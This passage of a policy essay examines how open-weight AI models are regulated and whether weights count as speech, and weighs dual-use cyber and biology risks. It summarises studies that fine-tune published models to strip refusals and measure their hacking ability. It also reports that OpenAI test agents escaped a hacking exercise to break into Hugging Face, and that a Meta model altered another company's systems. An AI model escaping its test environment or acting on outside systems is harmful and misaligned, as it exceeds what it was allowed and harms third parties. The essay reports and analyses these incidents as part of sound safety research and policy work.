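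No judge ruled on any of this. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". *Bernstein* had ended similarly, after the government conceded enough that the plaintiff no longer had a live dispute. Commerce could send the same kind of letter again, and its power to do so would be as uncertain as it was in June.

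### The voluntary review of August 2026

In August the Trump administration set up a safety review for new frontier models, the most capable ones. The review is supposed to be voluntary, and officials had no plans to publish its terms. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that open-weight models from American companies were exempt. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) understood the exemption to cover Chinese models as well.

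MacCarthy traces the exemption partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. The campaigners defended open models in general after some officials talked of restricting Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for alleged distillation. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but rejects this as a reason to exempt them from safety tests.

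His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, version 1.1, which Meta hosts, got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Deciding to publish a model's weights doesn't make it behave better, so it makes little sense to excuse version 1.2 on that basis from the tests that version 1.1 would face.

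Opponents answer that testing an open-weight model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around a hosted model's safeguards, for instance by retraining it. This is true but incomplete, since a company that hosts its model may notice the retraining and close the account. A stronger reply is that reviewers could remove the safeguards themselves and test the model without them. They would then learn what the model can do for someone who wants to misuse it, while the developer could still decide not to publish it.

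The exemption follows the same pattern as the published exclusion in export law. Awkwardly, this means officials review models that a company could still repair after release, but not models that nobody could repair. MacCarthy also considers the review voluntary "in name only", because a company that refuses risks another export order.

### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills to replace this improvised system. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

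| Bill | Who would test the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Official approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, before internal use as well as release |

Hashim and colleagues describe no separate treatment of open weights in any of the bills. If the final texts make no exception, developers who publish weights would, for the first time in American law, face the same checks as those who host their models. Checks before release would suit open weights, because only a test before release can keep dangerous weights from spreading. The MONITOR Act would go furthest. Its approval requirement would be a licence to publish, of the kind Bernstein fought, and would raise the constitutional question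 of whether weights are speech.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. For such actions, the bill rejects the claim that responsibility lies with the user. This liability might be a greater burden for a company that publishes weights, because the company cannot see what the model is doing or stop it. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. An emergency order could stop a company from publishing weights, but it could not stop people from using weights that were already published.

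### The European exemption and its limit

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes between open and closed models, except among the most powerful ones. Under Article 53, companies that supply general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on the models. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

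Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties if their licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and if they publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. This exemption is sensible, because people who can download and examine a model need less documentation about it. The copyright policy and the training summary are still compulsory, because nobody can work out from the weights alone what data the model was trained on.

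The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can add models below it to the category. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce any serious risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights, although it is unclear what protecting a model against theft means when anyone may download it.

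In Europe, the developer of a published model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations would have only the copyright and training-data duties, while the developer of one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ would have the full set. BIS's rule of January 2025 would have covered neither model, because both were below its threshold and it exempted published models of any size.

European developers don't need a licence to publish, so the Act avoids the feature of the encryption rules that American judges objected to most. It instead imposes duties on developers and penalises those who don't meet them, which means officials may discover a problem only after publication. The Commission can then require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but a developer that has published the weights can take down only its own copy.

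## Are model weights speech?

A developer who challenged the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as a prior restraint would first have to persuade a judge that weights are speech. No court appears to have ruled on whether they are.

The closest case concerned a model's answers rather than its weights. A mother sued Character.ai after her teenage son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, took his own life. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds, writing that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". An LLM, or large language model, is trained mainly on text. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argued that the judge was badly wrong, but the case settled before a higher court could rule on the question. In July 2026 Techdirt reported on a First Amendment challenge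 by Elon Musk's company xAI to a Minnesota law against software that undresses people in photographs. That dispute concerns what a tool does to a picture rather than the publication of weights.

### Numbers that nobody wrote

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models. It would have required developers either to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain catastrophic abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, or to take precautions against misuse. A developer who publishes weights can hardly take such precautions, so critics called the bill censorship. Rozenshtein and two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, answered the critics in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. The governor later vetoed the bill.

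The three disagreed about whether the bill was good policy but agreed that the constitutional objection was weak. They argued that nobody writes weights, because an automatic process produces them, and that nobody can read them. For an act to count as expression, the person generally has to intend a particular message that onlookers are likely to understand. A protester who burns a flag easily meets this test, but a company that uploads a file of several hundred billion numbers doesn't, since even its own engineers cannot say what message the numbers convey.

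Rozenshtein had earlier compared the source code of a toy model with its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but the weights are a list of numbers that even a skilled engineer cannot interpret without running the model or analysing it by computer.

According to the Lawfare essay, weights do not gain protection from the answers a model gives. ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers presumably know nothing, so the description is hardly their speech. Salib (2024) compares such answers to a child's speech, which does not express her parents' thoughts. On this view a model is a tool for expression, and the First Amendment protects tools less than it protects speech. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, treat sharing the weights as conduct and consider their position compatible with a listener's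 right to hear a model's answers.

The authorship point is the weakest part of this case. Nobody writes a seismograph's trace, yet a law against publishing earthquake records would restrict speech. Rozenshtein allows that the First Amendment may protect scientific data, but replies that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, not as a description of the world. That argument is better but isn't quite enough, because most people who obtain encryption source code also want to run it. Source code won protection because programmers write it partly for each other to read, so Rozenshtein needs to show that weights have no comparable use besides being run.

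### Weights as encoded speech

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024) that language models deserve the strongest protection. He distinguishes the algorithms that do the calculating when somebody runs a model from the weights, which are the data they calculate with. Both sides tend to call both of these "code". Judges have usually applied intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on instructions, and Paradis accepts this for most algorithms. But he argues that a language model's weights are different because they encode an enormous collection of human speech.

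People also choose the text a model is trained on. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social-media companies moderate posts, the Supreme Court wrote that expressive activity includes "presenting a curated compilation of speech originally created by others". An editor who fills a page with readers' letters is speaking, and Paradis sees no principled reason to treat a developer who selects training text differently. A model trained only on transcripts from the conservative channel Fox News would give very different answers from one trained only on transcripts from its liberal rival MSNBC. Chinese officials evidently agree that models carry ideas, since they check both training data and answers for political conformity.

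Paradis also answers the objection that nobody can read weights. Nobody can read the marks on a compact disc either, and a digital photograph is a string of numbers until software decodes it. Judges also protect music as speech, although it has no literal meaning.

The comparison with the disc is less convincing than it looks. A disc gives every buyer the same song that the musicians recorded, but a model doesn't normally reproduce its training text, and the same weights can produce speeches both for and against a new tax. Paradis admits that models abstract much further from their sources than ordinary compression does, but he doubts that this matters under existing law. It probably does matter to the argument about compilations, because newspaper readers see the letters that the editor chose, whereas a model's users never see the training collection.

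Paradis's example of the two news channels shows that a developer can express a point of view through training data. A law against slanted models would restrict that expression, and even the Lawfare essay says that judges would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. But a licence that depends on whether a model can break into a bank has nothing to do with the model's politics. *NetChoice* may also be weaker support than Paradis hopes. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* noted that almost every justice in the case doubted whether using AI tools is protected speech, at least for moderating posts.

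### The people who want the weights

In comments to NTIA, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil-liberties group, called weights "uniquely" expressive. It conceded that people cannot understand weights directly and that this might prove an important difference from source code. But it argued that users can "read" weights with the software that runs the model, and get essays, pictures and explanations from them.

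The Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Barthold also cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court threw out a bookseller's conviction for possessing an obscene book because booksellers who had to answer for the contents of every book would stock fewer of them, leaving the public with less to read. Barthold infers that a government cannot bypass the audience's rights by putting the burden on an AI company.

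This is a better argument than Paradis's, because it works even if no person wrote or read a weight. EFF relied on a version of it in June 2026, when it wrote that freedom of expression "requires access to these tools". It also accepted that serious cybersecurity risks might justify limited rules.

Rozenshtein anticipated the argument. He agrees that a ban on using models could violate users' rights, just as a ban on selling a video game would, even if the game's object code is not speech. But he says most people use models on a company's servers, so they don't need the weights. That reply was fair in 2024 but became weaker in June 2026, when Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 and its users lost the model overnight. Nobody could have taken a downloaded model away from them. People who don't want a company to see their questions also have a reason to want weights. Still, a right to use models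 does not include a right to download the most dangerous one, and a licensing rule that left hundreds of others available would burden users only slightly.

Researchers have a separate claim. CDT argued that the First Amendment applies if the government tries to stop people from expressing scientific knowledge about AI. When a laboratory publishes a model's weights with a paper, the weights are part of the paper's evidence, because other scientists can use them to repeat the laboratory's measurements, look for mistakes and test their own theories about how the model works.

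### Would it matter if people could read them?

Anyone who knows the formula of the toy spam filter described earlier can read its weights. They show that "prize" was a sign of spam in the training emails and "meeting" a sign of legitimate mail. If an economist printed similar numbers in a journal, that would certainly be speech. Weights can therefore be readable, but those of a large model are not, because there are so many of them and the effect of each one depends on the others.

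Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained models work inside, are trying to learn to read weights, and any progress they make weakens the claim that nobody can. The Lawfare essay observed in 2024 that leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing power even to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) wrote that the field still largely did not understand models' internals.

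Better interpretability may not change the legal answer much. People can learn from an object that is not speech, such as Kerr's padlock, and interpretability would not give weights an author who wrote them for colleagues to read. A developer would have more to gain from it under *Corley*, where Judge Newman asked only whether a programmer could learn from the code. But Newman then applied intermediate scrutiny because of what the code did, and he would presumably have treated weights the same way.

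Interpretability could help developers more at a later stage of a case. If engineers learned to permanently remove one dangerous ability from a model without damaging the rest, the government would find it harder to defend a ban on publishing the whole model.

Weights seem closest to object code when a business downloads them to run a customer-service program, and closest to scientific data when a researcher downloads them to study. They are not much like source code in either case. These differences would matter under the Third Circuit's ruling on gun files, in which the court told judges to consider how people use a file and who is communicating with whom. A university that releases a small model with a paper could do well under that test, and a company that releases a finished product would do worse. A single upload often serves both businesses and researchers, so its publisher faces the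 same uncertainty as a designer of gun files. If the Supreme Court takes the gun-file case, it may decide how much a publisher has to prove about a file's use and audience.

### One licence, three levels of protection

Suppose Congress forbids anyone to publish certain models' weights without a licence. The rule covers any model that, with its safeguards removed, can complete at least half of a standard set of tasks that involve breaking into well-defended networks. A developer applies for a licence to publish the weights of a model that completes 60% of them, and the licensing agency refuses.

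**If weights have no protection,** the government would only have to show a rational connection between the licence and a legitimate aim, such as preventing theft. A judge would normally leave the choice of threshold to Congress, and a cruder threshold based on training computation would probably survive too. Mark and Scher expect most of the legal difficulty to come from administrative law. They think an agency could not rely on an old statute for so large a power, and that ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI.

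The developer would still have some constitutional arguments. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would apply if someone published weights as a protest against regulation, although he expects the government to win under intermediate scrutiny. The agency also could not punish a company for its opinions by refusing it a licence. EFF made that argument about sanctions the Pentagon imposed on Anthropic after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons and domestic spying. A court temporarily blocked the sanctions.

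Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must name an important interest, which is relatively easy. The Lawfare essay points out that the Supreme Court has accepted aims as modest as preserving access to broadcast television and preventing petty crime. The government must also show that its aim is unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it can argue that the test measures what a model does to a network.

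The difficulty is showing that the licence works without restricting too much. A judge who followed *Junger* would want proof that the harm is real and that the rule would directly reduce it. The government would need evidence that a high score on the test predicts real break-ins, that this model would give attackers something they lack, and that refusing the licence would keep it from them for long enough to matter. A judge who followed *Corley* would ask for much less evidence. In 2024, CDT doubted that the available tests measured danger well and thought that the amount of computation used in training did not clearly track any specific risk. A threshold based on ability avoids the problem with computation but still relies on those tests.

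Judges have often upheld restrictions on software at this level. In a 2008 case that Mark and Scher describe, an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, but the judge let the charge stand. According to the Lawfare essay, a rule would fail if, for example, officials rejected applications without reading them or the standards were so high that nobody could ever meet them. Otherwise, the essay argues, a developer could lose even if no known method would make the model safe to release. It compares this to a ban on open fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it stops protesters from burning effigies.

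A judge who accepted Paradis's argument would apply strict scrutiny, but Mark and Scher point out another way to reach it. If the licence depended on whether a model could explain how to make a dangerous virus, officials would test the model by asking it questions and grading its answers. Instructions are speech even when they are appalling, so a judge could easily conclude that the rule depends on content. The hacking threshold is safer for the government, because the harm comes from what the model does to a machine and doesn't require anyone to learn anything from the model.

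The government would then need a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. Preventing mass deaths is surely compelling, but the government might have to act before anyone had died. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop an organisation from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups. The Court did not require proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher also cite *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), where the Court said a narrowly tailored rule need not be "perfectly tailored".

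*Holder* gives the government only limited support. The law in that case covered help given to listed groups, and the Court stressed that people could still speak independently. Someone who posts weights on a public website isn't coordinating with anyone. The government would also have to explain why narrower measures, such as sharing the weights with vetted researchers first or making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, would not be enough. It could perhaps do so for a model that had shown a dangerous ability in good tests, but it would have great difficulty justifying a rule based on guesses about future models.

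Paradis himself says that laws have sometimes survived strict scrutiny in national-security cases. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is more pessimistic about regulation and finds that the Court's rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate.

### What a lawful licence would need

Courts can also strike down a licensing scheme for speech because of its procedures, however good the reasons for it. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, was convicted of showing a film in the early 1960s without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that the censors would have approved it. The Supreme Court still overturned his conviction, because an exhibitor whose film was rejected could have waited months for a judge's decision.

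*Freedman v. Maryland* requires the censor to go to court and prove that the film is unlawful, instead of leaving the exhibitor to appeal. Any delay before the judge rules must be short and fixed in advance, and the judge must decide promptly. The Court mentioned, as one possible model, a New York procedure for obscene books that required the judge to rule within two days of the hearing. Other cases also require licensing laws to set clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a license for any reason they like.

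In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large gatherings in parks, the Court held that a city doesn't have to provide the *Freedman* safeguards if its permit rules have nothing to do with what people say. The city must still have adequate standards for deciding who gets a permit and let applicants challenge its decisions in court. The hacking licence might qualify for this exception, but the virus licence probably would not.

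In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any scheme for licensing them should include First Amendment protections without waiting for the courts to decide. Mark and Scher similarly advise policymakers to assume a high level of protection. This seems right, because the panel in *Bernstein* condemned the encryption rules for their procedures, and Congress can write good procedures without knowing how the Supreme Court will classify weights.

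For the hacking licence, the *Freedman* requirements might mean that the agency has to publish its tests and run them within 60 days. To refuse a licence, it would have to sue and persuade a judge. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the weights. If weights turned out not to be speech, developers would have received fairer treatment than the Constitution required.

The deadline is riskier for model weights than it was for films. Cinemas can stop showing a film that a judge wrongly allowed, but nobody can recall published weights. The Fifth Circuit had the same worry about gun files. An agency with too few staff might miss the deadline for the model it most needed to test. Congress could set a longer period, and a judge would probably accept one that the tests required, but cases about films and parades offer little guidance on how long it could be.

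The government's existing review of frontier models would not meet the requirement for clear standards if officials made it compulsory and applied it to speech. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the administration had still not released its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency orders against a single company. Such an order might face an even harder test if it stopped the company from publishing weights and a court treated them as speech. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the case as requiring the government to prove "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They describe one case in which the government succeeded for a time, in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked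 *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter with much the same information.

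## Are model weights dual-use in the same way as encryption and hacking tools?

The hypothetical licence for hacking models depended on a test of what a model can do. Publishers of encryption software and hacking tools have usually argued that technical tests cannot help, because defenders and attackers run the same instructions. This is even truer of weights than of a network scanner, since one file can look for holes in a bank's software, write a program that exploits them and explain a sonnet, with no separate part built for each job. But officials can set a model the task of breaking into a network and count the steps it completes, and they would learn far more from that than from reading the file.

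| | Can anyone specify the harmful function? | Who benefits? | Does the maker keep control after release? | Can the maker recall it? | What must a misuser add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | No, because hiding a crime and hiding a card number are the same operation | Almost everyone who uses a network, including criminals and spies | None over published code | No | Almost nothing |
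| Intrusion software sold as spyware | Partly, though the 2013 definition also covered testing tools | Police, intelligence agencies and governments that spy on critics | A lot, because customers need new exploits | In effect, by ending support | Little beyond a target |
| Remote-access tools | Only by asking whether the computer's owner agreed | Technicians, stalkers and thieves | Some, if the program checks for a valid licence | Sometimes | A way to get the program onto the victim's computer |
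| Published frontier weights | There is no single function, but tests can measure dangerous abilities | Businesses, researchers, defenders and attackers | None | No | Powerful computers, some skill in directing the model and, for biology, a laboratory |

Published weights combine two features that the older tools mostly had separately. Like PGP, they can't be recalled once released, and people can use a strong model to attack computers, as they do with spyware. Security patches for phones soon disable a stolen copy of spyware, but patches work less well against a published model because its user can have it search for flaws in the patched software.

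### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model. Testing gpt-oss-120b only as released would have revealed little about its potential for misuse, because users can retrain a published model to stop refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore examines whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving a novice real help in making a known biological threat. It also examines whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

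Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested what an attacker could do with an open-weight model. They assumed a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. Further training cut refusals to nearly zero without making the model less capable. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

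The biology version improved a good deal, but it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, and by a single point. OpenAI already offered o3 on its own servers and had rated it below High. The hacking version hardly improved, and neither it nor o3 completed an attack without hints in any of five simulated networks. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI answered no to both questions and released the weights.

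The company had an obvious interest in that result, but the study acknowledges its limits. For example, the training puzzles included no undiscovered flaws in real software, and other people might have better tools for directing the model. A bigger problem with comparing each release only to models that are already available is that small additions accumulate. If ten releases in a row are each 5% more capable than the last, the tenth is about 63% more capable than the model that preceded the first. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend judging absolute risk as well as marginal risk, the measure NTIA had wanted officials to use.

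### Novices in a laboratory

A high score on written biology questions may not translate into success in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a study of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. All had the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers were switched off, so the position of this half was a little like that of someone running downloaded weights.

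Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, the easiest of the three tasks, compared with 55% in the other group, though the difference could have been due to chance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

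The trial makes a very large effect unlikely for the models and users it tested, but it cannot rule out a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished them that two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have detected this only about 36% of the time.

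The models are also out of date. In June 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated its overall ability about equal to that of GPT-5.2, a hosted model from December 2025. So anyone can now download a model that is probably stronger overall than those the novices used, although nobody has repeated the trial with it.

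### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

A developer might avoid the problem by leaving the dangerous material out of the model's training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some of them, a program first removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, which was about 8% of the main training text. The filtered models showed much less knowledge of such threats than an unfiltered one and did about as well on unrelated subjects.

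The filtered models also withstood further training on 300 million tokens, or fragments of words, of the kind of text filtered out of their original training data. Earlier safeguards had withstood less than a tenth as much. But a filtered model could still answer a question if the user supplied a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard blocked this, but combining further training with supplied passages defeated every defence the researchers tried. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model.

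They also think that attackers would struggle to collect good training text, since the public biology dataset they used and its companion materials cost over $200,000 to make. That expense might stop an amateur but would hardly stop the team Wallace and colleagues imagined. Removing only some of the biology text from training may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several kinds of it in the training of gpt-oss and saw no substantial effect on what the model knew.

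The study tested small models with multiple-choice questions, so its results may not hold for a frontier model helping a real attacker. Still, it counts against the dual-use claim in biology. If a list of words can separate most of the dangerous knowledge from the rest, a developer can publish a model that is useful to a chemistry teacher but much less useful to someone making a weapon. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) recommends controlling specific high-risk abilities instead of whole models. Developers who publish weights have to apply those controls before release.

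Hacking ability is much harder to leave out of a model. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss usually failed at hacking puzzles because of general faults, not a lack of security knowledge. It managed its time badly, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches. A developer who corrects these faults to produce a better programmer will also produce a better hacker. This seems to have happened with Z.ai's next model, *GLM-5.3*. The company wrote on the model's download page that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the later stages of training. But Z.ai had also deliberately trained the model on hacking tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

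### What governments measured in 2026

The British and American governments both tested open-weight models in the summer of 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty and a simulated company network to attack, called The Last Ones. The network attack takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched the best hosted models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and one from nearly seven months earlier on the network.

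In July the two governments tested Kimi K3, from another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open-weight release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

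One success in ten may sound reassuring, but attempts are cheap. AISI put the cost of one at about $46 for GLM-5.2. If Kimi K3 cost the same and really succeeded a tenth of the time, ten attempts would cost $460 and the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulated network in the test had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers had already given the model access. A real company would be harder to attack repeatedly, because somebody might notice the first failed attempt.

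Kimi K3 did much worse on ExploitBench, a harder test in which a model must build exploits for known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. It did not achieve the most severe outcome, running an attacker's own code, in any of 41 tasks. The leading American models, with their outer safeguards off, achieved it in about 20.

These results were soon out of date. In August Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploitation, and that of the models it compared, only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. The security company Irregular noted in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that every model scored zero on its test of long attacks at the end of 2025. Hosted models began to solve parts of that test in early 2026, and Kimi K3 later did too. People therefore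 need less skill of their own to misuse these models. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) had reported that even the best hosted models still depended heavily on people to direct and check their work.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose but never refused to build exploits in ten tasks that stated none. Its training evidently taught it to react to a user's stated intentions, which an attacker can leave out. CAISI tested only the model as published, so people who remove its safeguards would get even fewer refusals.

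Safeguards can also block defenders. Over the summer, OpenAI's test agents escaped from a hacking exercise and broke into Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing open-weight models. Hugging Face staff asked leading American models to help investigate, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reported. An attacker and a victim can ask a model the same questions, so the dual-use claim holds up well for individual requests. Testers can rank whole models by hacking ability, but neither they nor the developers know how to separate the ability to attack from the ability to defend.

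### Finding flaws, exploiting them and repairing them

If a model helps both sides, the defenders' claim depends on which side gains more. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations its Mythos Preview model to secure important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them, two skills that people often treat as one.

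Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may have found more flaws partly because they searched much harder.

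The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in the code and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. The start-up AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview.

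If modest models that people can already download are good at finding flaws, then publishing a much stronger one mainly adds skill at exploiting them. Attackers need that skill more, because they have to exploit a flaw to get in, while defenders can repair it without doing so. Defenders still get some benefit, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, as security researchers said during the Wassenaar dispute, and Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws was that people wasted less time on false alarms.

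Tests of GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found it about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. CAISI found it far behind them on ExploitBench, where it scored 21% of the available points and Mythos Preview scored 57%. So in June 2026 the best open-weight model was closer to the frontier at the work defenders mostly do than at exploitation. That imbalance may not have lasted the summer, because the gains Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3 were largest in exploitation.

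Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. Farmer's 1996 survey and the weak ciphers that survived until 2015 suggest that this can take years. AI may make the delay more dangerous. ExploitBench gives the model the official repair along with the faulty program, so it comes close to measuring how well an attacker could use a published repair against people who haven't installed it. Cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned in June that AI was shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation, as Uren (2026) reported in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. A large bank can respond by installing repairs faster, but a small hospital with one overworked technician may not be able to.

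### The case for giving defenders the weights

In July 2026, more than 200 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter published by Microsoft. The letter argued that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders therefore "need access to models with comparable capabilities". It also said that open models let many teams look for vulnerabilities, but conceded that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

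Much of this is an argument for access, and a company can give access to a model without publishing the weights. Glasswing worked this way, and the defensive gains in Epoch AI's review came from a model that Anthropic kept on its own servers. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. Z.ai could also have found those flaws without publishing the weights.

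Privacy and guaranteed continued access depend on having the weights, and both matter to an organisation investigating a break-in. The letter could have emphasised this more. A hosted service with a special programme for known defenders might prevent the refusals that Hugging Face met, but small organisations would probably be the last to be admitted.

OpenAI signed the letter in July, and in August its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which quoted the warning, suggested the alarm might be excessive, given Kimi K3's failures on ExploitBench. Signing the letter and giving the warning are compatible if the danger depends on the model. Anthropic's Dario Amodei took roughly that view. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia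 come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), he called open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" a public good and wanted safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. Anthropic sells access to hosted models and Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones, so both had a financial interest.

A delay between giving defenders a model and publishing its weights could preserve many of the benefits. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag the best hosted models by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, and describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare. Z.ai added its own delay with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks while selected security companies had access to the model. This was more than the law required, but two weeks is hardly enough time to find the flaws in a large product, let alone fix them and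 get everyone to install the fixes.

The defenders' claim therefore looks reasonable for models that are good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, and doubtful for models that are excellent at both. Measuring how many break-ins a published model prevents and how many it causes would settle the question, but nobody has done this yet.

### A laboratory and a forum seller

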